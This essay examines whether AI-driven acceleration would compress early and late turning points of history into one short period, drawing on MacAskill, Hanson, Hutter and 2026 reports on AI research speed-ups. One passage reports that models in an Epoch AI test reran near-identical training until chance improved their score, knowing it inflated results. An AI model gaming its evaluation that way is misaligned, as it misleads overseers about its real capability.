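# Compressed history after AGI: would early and late turning points fall in one short period?

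## Hinges of history and the choice between acting now and saving

A hinge of history is a time when people's choices have unusually large effects on the long-run future. The phrase comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that "We live during the hinge of history." His reasons were that the world had never changed so fast and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. He thought that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy.

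Longtermists, who judge actions mainly by their effects on the very distant future, have argued for years about whether the present is the decisive time in history. Someone who believes it is should spend their money and effort now, while someone who believes the decisive time is further off has a reason to save. Some longtermists expect several decisive moments, beginning with the arrival of very capable AI and followed by choices about constitutions, the rights of digital minds and the settlement of space. If AI speeds up change enough, all of these could fall within a few years or even months, and there might be no later decisive period to save for.

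### What makes a time influential

Parfit made his claim in passing, in books about other things, and never really argued for it in print. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill tried to work out what it would take for the claim to be true, first in the blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) and then in a book chapter. *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill 2020) describes two worldviews that could lie behind Parfit's remark. One is the "time of perils", a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, technology has advanced faster than wisdom, so the risk of extinction is unusually high, and it will fall once people learn restraint or live on several planets. The other is value lock-in, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, people are approaching a technology, most likely AI more intelligent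 than humans, that could let whoever is in charge at the time keep their values in force indefinitely.

Both pictures leave "important" vague, so MacAskill replaced it with "influentialness", which he could compare across times. The influentialness of a time is the expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. He acknowledged that other measures were possible and chose this one because it bears on whether an altruist should give now or later, whereas a measure of how dramatic a period is would not help with that decision.

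This measure concerns what a person can do, which has some slightly odd consequences. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics would count as highly influential even if they never tried. A hunter-gatherer whose choices happened to fix the whole human future would not count as highly influential if they had no way of knowing it. Influence therefore depends partly on knowledge, which is a reason to pass resources on to people who know more. Suppose you have a 60% chance of picking the right use for some money, worth 1 unit of value if you are right and nothing if you are wrong, and a later person has an 80% chance. Passing the money on is then worth 0.2 units more than spending it yourself.

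MacAskill fits influentialness into a model by Philip Trammell. In the model, the good done by spending at a given time depends on how much is spent, how quickly extra spending becomes less effective, and a scale factor for the opportunities available then. Influentialness is only the scale factor, so a less influential time can still be the better time to spend if there is much more to spend by then.

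### The case for patience

The standard case for saving is that civilisation may last for billions of years, so an altruist who waits two centuries loses almost none of the future they hope to affect, while their resources grow. MacAskill assumes a real return of 5% a year, which multiplies a sum about 17,000 times over 200 years. Some of that gain would matter less if everyone else had grown richer too, so his estimate of the sum's share of the world economy is perhaps more useful. If returns run one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, that share rises about sevenfold over the same period.

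Investment in this sense includes more than saving money. MacAskill also counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists, people who give everyone's good equal weight. For example, recruiting two students who share your aims and will later recruit others is a way of investing.

Ben Todd, writing for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguished patient longtermists from urgent ones. Patient longtermists hold that the crucial moment to act lies in the future and that the main task today is to prepare for it. They favour research into priorities, a movement that grows slowly and lasts, savings for later longtermists to use, and skills that will prove useful over a career. Urgent longtermists think that present threats, above all AI, need work now. The two groups differ only in degree, since patient longtermists would still spend something on making AI safe, though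 much less, and most people in the debate give some credence to both views. Toby Ord, probably the best-known defender of the view that our time is among the most influential there will ever be, commented under Todd's piece that he was very sympathetic to patience. He reckoned that the key period had already lasted 75 years and that more important times could easily lie a century ahead.

MacAskill wrote in his chapter that, for deciding what to do today, it makes little difference whether the most influential time is one century or one thousand years away, because there is an argument for saving in either case. We have an argument for acting at once only if our own lifetimes are far more influential than the times after our deaths. This matters a great deal when AI is considered, because a hinge five years away counts as "now", and so does a whole series of hinges spread over the five years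 after it. MacAskill did not divide the time more finely.

### Is this the hinge?

MacAskill doubted that we live at the hinge of history. He tested the strong claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that goes on to settle the stars. He gave two arguments against it, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen answered both.

MacAskill used base rates to argue against the hypothesis that we live at the hinge of history. Before looking at any evidence, he reasoned, you should treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives (the self-sampling assumption). If people settle even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way with populations like Earth's, there will be a trillion trillion future people, and the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. A more modest hundred trillion people still gives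 one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that favours the hypothesis by a factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 gives a factor of around 3, and the case for a hinge rests on informal arguments. MacAskill also found the conclusion itself fishy. If someone concludes that they live at the most important moment ever, he argued, they have more likely made a mistake in their reasoning. He cites Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty in China, who urged his ruler to seize the one moment in ten thousand ages.

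Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replied that this argument addresses a different claim. Parfit called the present decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that humanity does survive and fills the galaxy. The natural repair is to assume only that the *expected* number of people is astronomical. Let N be the number of people, in millions. The prior chance of being in the top million is then the average of 1/N over all possible futures, written E(1/N). This can be vastly larger than 1/E(N), one divided by the average N, because short futures contribute most to the average of 1/N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, some thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's figure. The mathematics is right, but nearly all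 of the extra probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. The low prior still applies to hinge claims about choices such as the division of space, which presuppose a long future.

MacAskill's other argument is an induction from history. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that mice sprang from piles of straw and that witches could summon storms, had no idea how vast the future might be, and held moral views that most people now find appalling. We would much rather such a person had passed their money on to us than spent it on their own notion of doing good. MacAskill admits that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear-cut, but it supports the same conclusion. Scientists only developed the idea of a nuclear winter in the 1980s, for example. He argues that growing knowledge has made each age more influential than the one before, and that because knowledge will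 keep growing, later people should be more influential than we are.

Mogensen replies that nobody can assess this trend without a clear line between spending and investing, which MacAskill does not supply. Increasing the number of altruists counts as investment, yet MacAskill names the chance to shape the values of the age as a possible exception to the poor opportunities of 1600, which makes it look like spending. Defining investment as any use of resources for the sake of the distant future would not help, because everything longtermists do would then be investment, leaving no choice between the two. The choice today is also between spending and investing, so what matters is how the gap between the good each can do has changed over time. If the good one can do by investing has always risen exactly as fast as the good one can do by spending, the upward trend gives no reason to save. Answering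 this objection seems to require a history of both quantities.

MacAskill thought rapid growth was the best argument against his view. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2% a year, 10,000 years of growth would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so the present pace must be temporary. A period of rapid invention is also more likely to produce the critical inventions. In 2020 he replied that this was a reason to single out the next few thousand years, but gave little reason to single out our own decades.

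By 2025 he had largely changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours that people who reasoned from the mechanics of a situation had made better predictions about COVID-19, solar power and AI than those who extended broad historical trends. He added that spending on AI was going from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, and that this makes the next five or ten years special in a concrete way. The tally of predictions was informal, by his own account, and he said that superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction) tend not to share his views. Still, it addresses the weakest point in his old position, the assumption that arguments about AI could never be strong evidence.

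The argument over whether the present is *the* hinge may matter less than its participants supposed. Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, examined six definitions of the term and proposed another. None fully met their three criteria, which concerned human agency, relevance to decisions and implications for resources. They concluded that one can justify strong action on particular risks without showing that the present is the unique or most critical moment. That seems right. The looser sense of "hinge", a time of unusually large and lasting effects, also has the advantage of allowing several hinges.

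### Early hinges, late hinges and lock-in

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to match skilled humans across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid gains in AI capability, driven largely by AI that does AI research.

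The early hinge is the arrival of transformative AI, including whether humans keep control of it. A late hinge is a decisive choice that comes afterwards, such as a constitutional settlement or the division of space. Not everyone believes in late hinges. A common view is that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, is the only real challenge, because aligned superintelligence would solve every other problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) rejects this view because some challenges will come before aligned superintelligence does, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

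A hinge's effects last because of lock-in. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the long-term future is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and there is much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still at all likely. Human extinction is one example. Another is global coordination becoming permanently infeasible once many independent groups have sent settlers off in different directions. They worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

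Ord had instead defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. If a ruler could change course at any time but never will, the society may still be open by Ord's definition, while Finnveden and colleagues would call it locked in, which is surely more useful. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls their definition the best he knows of. However, it sets no clear threshold for how much uncertainty has to disappear, and it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's first guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

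### The collapse claim

These terms allow a more exact statement of the thought that AI might leave no "later" to save for. The collapse claim holds that early and late hinges would fall in one short period, so that acting now and saving for later would no longer differ in practice. It rests on four premises:

1. Change after transformative AI is very fast.
2. New technology triggers the great later decisions, so they arrive when it does.
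3. People settle each of these decisions soon after it arises, and the result is hard to reverse.
4. The timing of action matters only if the hinges lie far apart.

If all four are true the conclusion follows, and the sections that follow test them.

The first three already have defenders. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with a rapid series of decisions that are hard to undo. Finnveden and colleagues add that people might settle things early because faster thinking would speed up wars and shifts of power along with technology. Human leaders who merely wanted to stay safe and keep their positions for a normal lifetime might therefore have to make society far more stable than it would otherwise be. Forethought is vaguer about the pace and expects the relevant technologies to arrive "over a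 period of just years or decades". Savings would grow by very different amounts across that range. At a 5% return, they grow by about 16% in three years and more than fourfold in thirty.

The same arithmetic makes the premise about timing appealing, since money takes two centuries to grow 17,000-fold. Returns might be far higher around an intelligence explosion, as MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. But the case for patience also rested on later people knowing more, and the example of the 60% and 80% chances holds however many years separate the two people. Waiting eighteen months could still be worth it if very fast learning in that time would let a donor choose much better.

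## What it means to compress history

The collapse claim assumes that change after transformative AI is very fast, which can't be tested until "fast" is defined. History is compressed when changes that would have taken decades or centuries happen in a much shorter time. The degree of compression is the estimated time a set of changes would have taken at the old pace, divided by the time they actually take. For example, a century of progress in ten years is compression by a factor of ten.

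The estimate of the old pace is the least precise part of the calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what technology you would expect by 2125 if progress continued at roughly the rate of the last hundred years, and then imagine all of it arriving within a decade. They count scientific discoveries and other intellectual advances as technological progress, as well as machines and medicines. Two people could easily disagree about whether a given decade had contained a century's worth of such progress, so the compression factor is only accurate to an order of magnitude.

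### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold speedup by applying it to the past. They imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. If social changes speed up as well, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and the United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form in less than eight months.

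Nuclear weapons are the most alarming part of the compressed history. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Nuclear close calls then average more than one a year. The Cuban missile crisis, which actually lasted thirteen days, starts in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

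Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, wrote in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that if the group handling the Cuban missile crisis had had to decide in twenty-four hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". The Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (2012), by Graham Allison of Harvard, draws on Robert Kennedy's private papers to report that he had no doubt the president, given only 48 hours to choose a response, would have ordered an air strike on the missile sites and then an invasion. Allison thinks the Soviet commander in Cuba would almost certainly have answered with about 100 tactical nuclear weapons, which the president did not know were on the island. In the tenfold version the entire crisis takes 31 hours, so a president thinking at normal speed would have had even less time than the 48 hours in which,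 by his brother's account, he would have chosen the air strike.

This is one participant's opinion about a course that nobody took, so it is weak evidence about crises in general. The sentence about twenty-four hours also describes a case in which the deliberations had become public, which would have added its own pressures. Robert Kennedy did not think time alone was enough. He recalled that the advisers were nearly unanimous before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and he gave part of the credit for the better decision in 1962 to people from different departments who argued with one another. He also remarked that, perhaps surprisingly, leaders do have time for debate in most great crises. Leaders in a compressed century might not have that time.

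### Why the speed-up has to be uneven

Taken literally, though, the story is not frightening. If every process in 1928 ran ten times faster, the president would also think ten times faster. The 31 hours would hold as many thoughts, meetings and drafts as the thirteen days did, and the crisis would end the same way. Twenty minutes sounds terrifying only because we imagine the president thinking at the ordinary speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that under a uniform speed-up the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that it is a philosophical question whether such a speed-up would make any meaningful difference.

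In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already considered this for a society of software minds in a virtual world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings at the same rate, the inhabitants cannot tell, because everything they could measure speeds up along with their thoughts. They would notice only if they could observe the outside universe, which would appear to slow down.

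The same goes for saving. Suppose two hinges would have come fifty years apart, and everything then speeds up tenfold, including returns on investments and the rate at which donors learn. The hinges now come five years apart, but money that used to earn 5% a year still grows about elevenfold between them, and donors still learn as much. A short gap on the calendar therefore cannot establish the collapse claim unless some relevant process speeds up less than the rest.

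Hutter also finds that speeding up an agent's environment, but not the agent, has the same effect as slowing the agent down. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this idea to history as "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while human thought and institutions speed up less or not at all.

Suppose each process has its own speed-up factor, with 1 meaning that it runs at its past pace. If technology speeds up by a factor of T and human deliberation by a factor of D, the deliberation available for each new development changes by a factor of D/T. A uniform tenfold speed-up gives 10/10, or 1, so the amount per development stays the same. If technology runs ten times faster while people think and meet at their old pace, the ratio is 1/10. It is also 1/10 if technology runs a hundred times faster and AI advisers somehow make deliberation ten times faster. Far more would change each year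 in the hundredfold world, but its people would have as much deliberation per invention as people in a tenfold world without AI advice.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer an equivalent case that is easier to imagine. The century from 1925 to 2025 keeps its real length and all its inventions, but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. That is a tenth of a waking day of 16 hours and 40 minutes, so over the hundred years people get the waking hours of a normal decade. At a hundredfold speed-up, the waking day shrinks to ten minutes, which is enough time to read the headlines but hardly enough to discuss them with anyone.

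If change sped up a hundredfold, a decade would contain a thousand years of it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this might be closer to what happens. He described a medieval king who found out two months ago that he descended from monkeys and is now trying to replace his bows and arrows with atomic weapons to fight a country he has never heard of.

The short waking day understates the problem in one respect. Over a real century, several generations of leaders hold office, and the later ones grew up with inventions that baffled their predecessors. In a compressed decade, the same people mostly stay in charge. If the century from 1925 were compressed this way, a minister who took office at 45 could be regulating the internet at 55. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that institutions usually learn by trial and error on the scale of human lifetimes, and here they would have only a small part of a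 lifetime.

In another respect, the comparison is too pessimistic. According to Hutter, a faster environment does not necessarily make an agent dumber, because the agent receives more information for each action it takes. He compares this to having slow colleagues who suddenly start answering quickly. If the agent can process the extra information, its decisions become better informed, though less reasoned. For example, a president in the compressed 1928 might have received new satellite photographs every few minutes but had no time to debate what they meant.

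### Each process has its own limit

Two factors are too few to describe a real speed-up. AI would probably help most in fields that can progress through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill gives nutrition as an example of a really slow field. An ideal trial of how diet early in life affects lifespan would take 70 years, and greater intelligence couldn't shorten it because the subjects would still age at the same rate.

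Rules can cause delays as long as those caused by biology. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may be why a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If technology advances ten times faster, 150 days' worth of change at today's pace would happen during a 15-day notice period, and at a hundred times faster, more than four years' worth would. MacAskill expects government to lag behind private companies in using AI for advice, partly because of data privacy and procurement rules.

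Institutions might try to make up the difference by working longer hours. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, suggested a Congress that sits around the clock, with members coming and going. MacAskill thought this might add some working time but not nearly enough, and that even getting agreement to do it would probably take too long. Adding people is also a poor substitute for adding time. Hutter sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals in a decision and the intelligence of the result. Robert Kennedy valued how the advisers in 1962 argued, disagreed and then argued some more. Each round of argument built on the last, so ten committees meeting for one day each could not replace one group meeting for ten days.

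Scientific work has the same structure. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guesses that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. The first would be an average speed-up of 100 to 200 times and the second 100 times, so the size of the speed-up doesn't explain his greater doubt about the second. He explains it by the delays in research. Cell cultures take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries have to wait for others. AI could produce more results by running a huge number of experiments at once, but a series of experiments that each depend on the last would still take as long as all its steps combined.

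Physical delays can limit the overall speed-up even when AI makes thinking much faster. Suppose a project needs W years of thinking and L years of waiting for the physical world, and AI makes the thinking k times faster. The project then takes L + W/k years. With nine years of thinking and one of waiting, a thousandfold gain in thinking speed cuts the total from ten years to slightly over one, an overall speed-up of just under tenfold. Claims about compression should therefore include the length of the period as well as the speed-up factor, since a hundredfold speed-up may be possible over ten years even if it is impossible over one.

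### Four clocks

It helps to distinguish four measures of time. Calendar time is the same for everybody. Technological time is how many years the same progress would have taken at the old pace. Human deliberation time measures how much thinking and arguing people have done. For an unaided human (one who decides without advice or analysis from advanced AI), it keeps pace with the calendar at best and falls behind whenever an institution waits for its next scheduled meeting. Experienced time is how many years a fast digital mind has lived through from its own perspective.

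An argument that Hutter takes from Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how far experienced time can diverge from calendar time. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and AI systems running on those computers become the researchers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. After n doublings, the researchers have experienced 2n years, while 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) calendar years have passed. After ten doublings, they have experienced 20 years, and the calendar is a day and a half short of four years. All further doublings would fit into the remaining day and a half. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out infinitely many doublings, but even the first few put experienced time well ahead of calendar time.

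The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, tried to work out what it would be like to live in such a period. His "ems" are computer models of scanned human brains that behave much like the originals. Ems are cheap to copy, so they take over most jobs, and their economy doubles every month or so. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* puts their typical speed at 1,000 times that of humans and the length of the em era at perhaps a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. Bosses run faster than their workers, and retired ems run far slower than either, so the era would feel longer to some ems than to others.

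Some readers objected that other kinds of AI would arrive a few hours after the first ems, making the era too short to be worth a book. Hanson replied in a blog post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, that the economy might easily double ten more times. Ems would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling, so that their early training stayed useful. Ten doublings, or ten calendar months, would then contain at least ten centuries of experience, "a whole age of change".

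The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so doubling every month would be 180 times faster. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about 83 years per doubling, so its economy would seem more stable to it than ours does to us. An unaided human would experience only one month per doubling. If half of the growth came from making more ems, a possibility Hanson raises, innovation would be half as fast, but humans would still have only two months to absorb as much innovation as now arrives in fifteen years.

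| Clock | A century in a decade | Two years of Hanson's em era |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 10 years | 2 years |
| Technological change | 100 years' worth | About 360 years' worth, if all growth comes from innovation |
| Deliberation by unaided humans | 10 years at most | 2 years at most |
| Experienced time of a typical fast mind | Not part of the scenario | About 2,000 years |

Hanson expected emulations to arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, a forecast that now looks wrong. But the same arithmetic applies to any mind that runs fast, whether or not it is a copy of a brain. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes AI that could take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies, although the physical world and slower software might hold it back. At that speed, each copy would do 20 to 200 years of thinking in two calendar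 years. It is unclear whether such systems would experience any of that time, so for them the last clock is perhaps better read as a measure of how much thinking they do.

### One hinge or many?

Imagine two calendar years in which machines do centuries of thinking. Does that period contain one hinge or many?

"Centuries of thinking" could mean a long span of thought by one mind or the combined work of many. One mind running at 100 times human speed for two years does 200 years of thinking, in which each idea can build on all the earlier ones. A hundred minds at human speed also do 200 years of work together, but each has thought for only two years. As Hutter notes, a larger population of digital minds may invent more per year without any individual speeding up. The period is longer for an individual only if that individual's mind runs faster. A million copies at ten times human speed would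 do 20 million years of work in two years, but no copy would live through more than 20 years.

Now suppose the two years include two late turning points: a settlement on the rights of digital minds in the third month and a division of space in the twentieth. They are seventeen months apart, so both could fall within a single term of a member of the US House of Representatives. An AI system running at 100 times human speed would experience about 140 years between them. A typical em would experience about 1,400, roughly the time from the early seventh century to today.

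The number of turning points depends on whose choices count. If ems hold the votes, their society will have had forty generations' worth of time to regret the settlement on rights before it divides space, so it makes little sense to treat the two decisions as one event. If unaided humans make both decisions, much the same people will make them with much the same opinions, and the two years look more like a single turning point. Hanson expects that human lives would not change greatly in the em era, while em lives would differ from ours as much as ours do from those of farmers and foragers.

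Mixed cases seem more likely than either of these. Fast minds might do the analysis while humans keep the final say, so that the advice humans hear in the twentieth month rests on 140 more years of thought than the advice they heard in the third. Hutter imagines fast minds slowing their speech to the highest rate a human brain can digest. Humans would pick up some of what the fast minds had learned that way, and might be much better placed to choose in the twentieth month than in the third, even though they had done only seventeen months of thinking themselves.

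In practice, two decisions are separate turning points for the people or minds making them if they can see the results of the first and use what they learn in the second, however close together the decisions fall. Seventeen months would be enough for a human donor who wants to move money from one cause to another, but probably too short for someone who has to found an institution, recruit its staff and earn the trust of governments before the next decision.

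## How fast change after AGI might be

The premise that change after transformative AI is very fast covers several different kinds of change. Better software needs little besides thinking and computing time, but most sciences also need experiments, and industry needs factories to be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose compressed century illustrated the idea, also give the most detailed argument that change will be this fast. They think AI will probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

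### The research-effort argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with human researchers. The world has roughly ten million of them, and their total effort grows by less than 5% a year.

AI research effort can be measured by the number of human researchers working remotely who would make the same contribution. By a 2025 estimate, current trends would make it grow about 25-fold a year. One trend is the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability, which was falling about tenfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The other is the computing power available for running models, which was growing about 2.5 times a year. If developers use both gains to run more copies, the number of copies grows 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year.

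Hardly anyone would notice this growth while AI contributes little. Suppose humans supply 100 units of research effort and AI supplies 1. A year later, humans supply 104 and AI supplies 25, so the total has risen 28%, from 101 to 129. The year after that, humans supply 108 and AI supplies 625, and the total is almost six times the previous year's. AI reaches parity, contributing as much as all human researchers together, partway through that second year.

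The 25-fold figure could be too low, since developers can also use the gains to run smarter models, and improvements made after a model's main training run would raise the figure to 75-fold. It could also be too high, since training runs can grow only perhaps another 10,000-fold before power supply and other limits stop them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give several scenarios, which differ mainly in whether AI starts to improve its own software.

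| Scenario | Period | AI improves its own software | Growth in AI research effort | Total growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Decade from 2025 | No | At least 12-fold a year | 10^11 |
| Rapid | Decade from 2025 | Yes | At least 50-fold a year | 10^17 |
| Conservative | Decade after parity | No | About 5-fold a year | 10^7 |
| Aggressive | Decade after parity | Yes | About 25-fold a year | 10^14 |

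Extra effort does not bring extra progress in proportion. To convert one into the other, they use an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive because people find the easy ideas first. Following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, they set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If effort grows 4% a year, technology then grows at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, and reaches about 3.5 times its starting level after a century.

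To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology has to grow ten times as fast. Research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow 40% a year for ten years to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. Even the conservative scenario has a ten-million-fold increase, which in this model produces more than 300 years of progress in ten years. The argument would therefore hold even if the trend estimates were far off, but it is more vulnerable to an error in the equation.

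### Software that improves itself

The rapid and aggressive scenarios assume a software feedback loop in which AI finds better algorithms, these make AI a better researcher, and the improved AI finds better algorithms again, all without new chips. By contrast, most inventions help their inventors only once. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which must have saved Xerox's engineers some trips to the library while they designed its successor but did not lead to explosive progress in photocopiers.

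The loop keeps going if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software, because every round then comes faster than the one before. If each doubling achieves less, the first AI researchers might double the performance of the next generation, which then multiplies performance by only 1.5, and the burst of progress soon fades.

In the equation, each doubling of effort eventually yields λ/β doublings of technology. For the whole economy, this ratio is 0.75/2.4, or about 0.3, far too low for a loop. The loop therefore requires software to be several times easier to improve than technology in general. Estimates for particular kinds of software are generally above 1, and on that basis MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even. Software could still improve a great deal during the loop, since they estimate very roughly that language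 models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person's brain uses by adulthood.

### AI research in 2026

By late 2026 the leading AI companies had begun to report how much AI was speeding up their own research, and their estimates were rather different. The highest measured estimate is for Anthropic and comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which had deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) gives the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. It had seen no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

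Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to keep the information from other AI developers. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations.

With λ at 0.75, doubling the pace of progress requires about 2.5 times the research effort. If the estimate is right and AI supplies most of the increase, its contribution at Anthropic is already near that of the human researchers, though this is only one field at one company. Another year of 25-fold growth in AI's contribution would then multiply total effort by 13 and the pace by nearly seven, before any allowance for harder ideas or scarce computing power. A speed-up that stays near two through 2027 would be good evidence that the research-effort argument leaves out something important.

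Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI research had not accelerated significantly from end to end, though AI was automating some parts of it. Google attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people, according to figures from the report cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

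In an interview published on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He used the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, although it usually means AI building its own successors. The News International also links his remarks to a faster release schedule, as Google launched four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. A lab can release models more often without making faster progress, so the interview and the October report may be compatible. But Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with some of the progress, and he gave no measurement to compare with the earlier one.

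Experiments in which AI does research by itself favour the more cautious account. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and a fair comparison cut the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and their transcripts show they had recognised that this would inflate the results.

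The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human paper, but they still fell short of its results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. They also found that recent models did far better at the task than models from a year earlier would have. The test used only one target paper, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI research in general.

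*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published on the website of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives similar evidence from two case studies. In each, an agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors graded the agent's work. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results.

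METR found the same kind of gap two weeks after its report on Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially at some work but did worse at work that called for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Developers can train a model intensively when a computer can check the answers, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction.

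These failures are compatible with Anthropic working twice as fast. If engineering takes half of a research team's time and AI does all of it instantly, the team's pace doubles. It cannot get faster until AI also takes over some of the choosing and judging. So a twofold speed-up could be the start of a feedback loop, or it could be most of the gain available from automating engineering.

Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment, judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz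 reads the evidence similarly but adds that the estimates could be wrong or that research could still hit a bottleneck. The forecasting service FutureSearch gives only about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one of its own thresholds for automated or accelerated AI research by the end of 2027.

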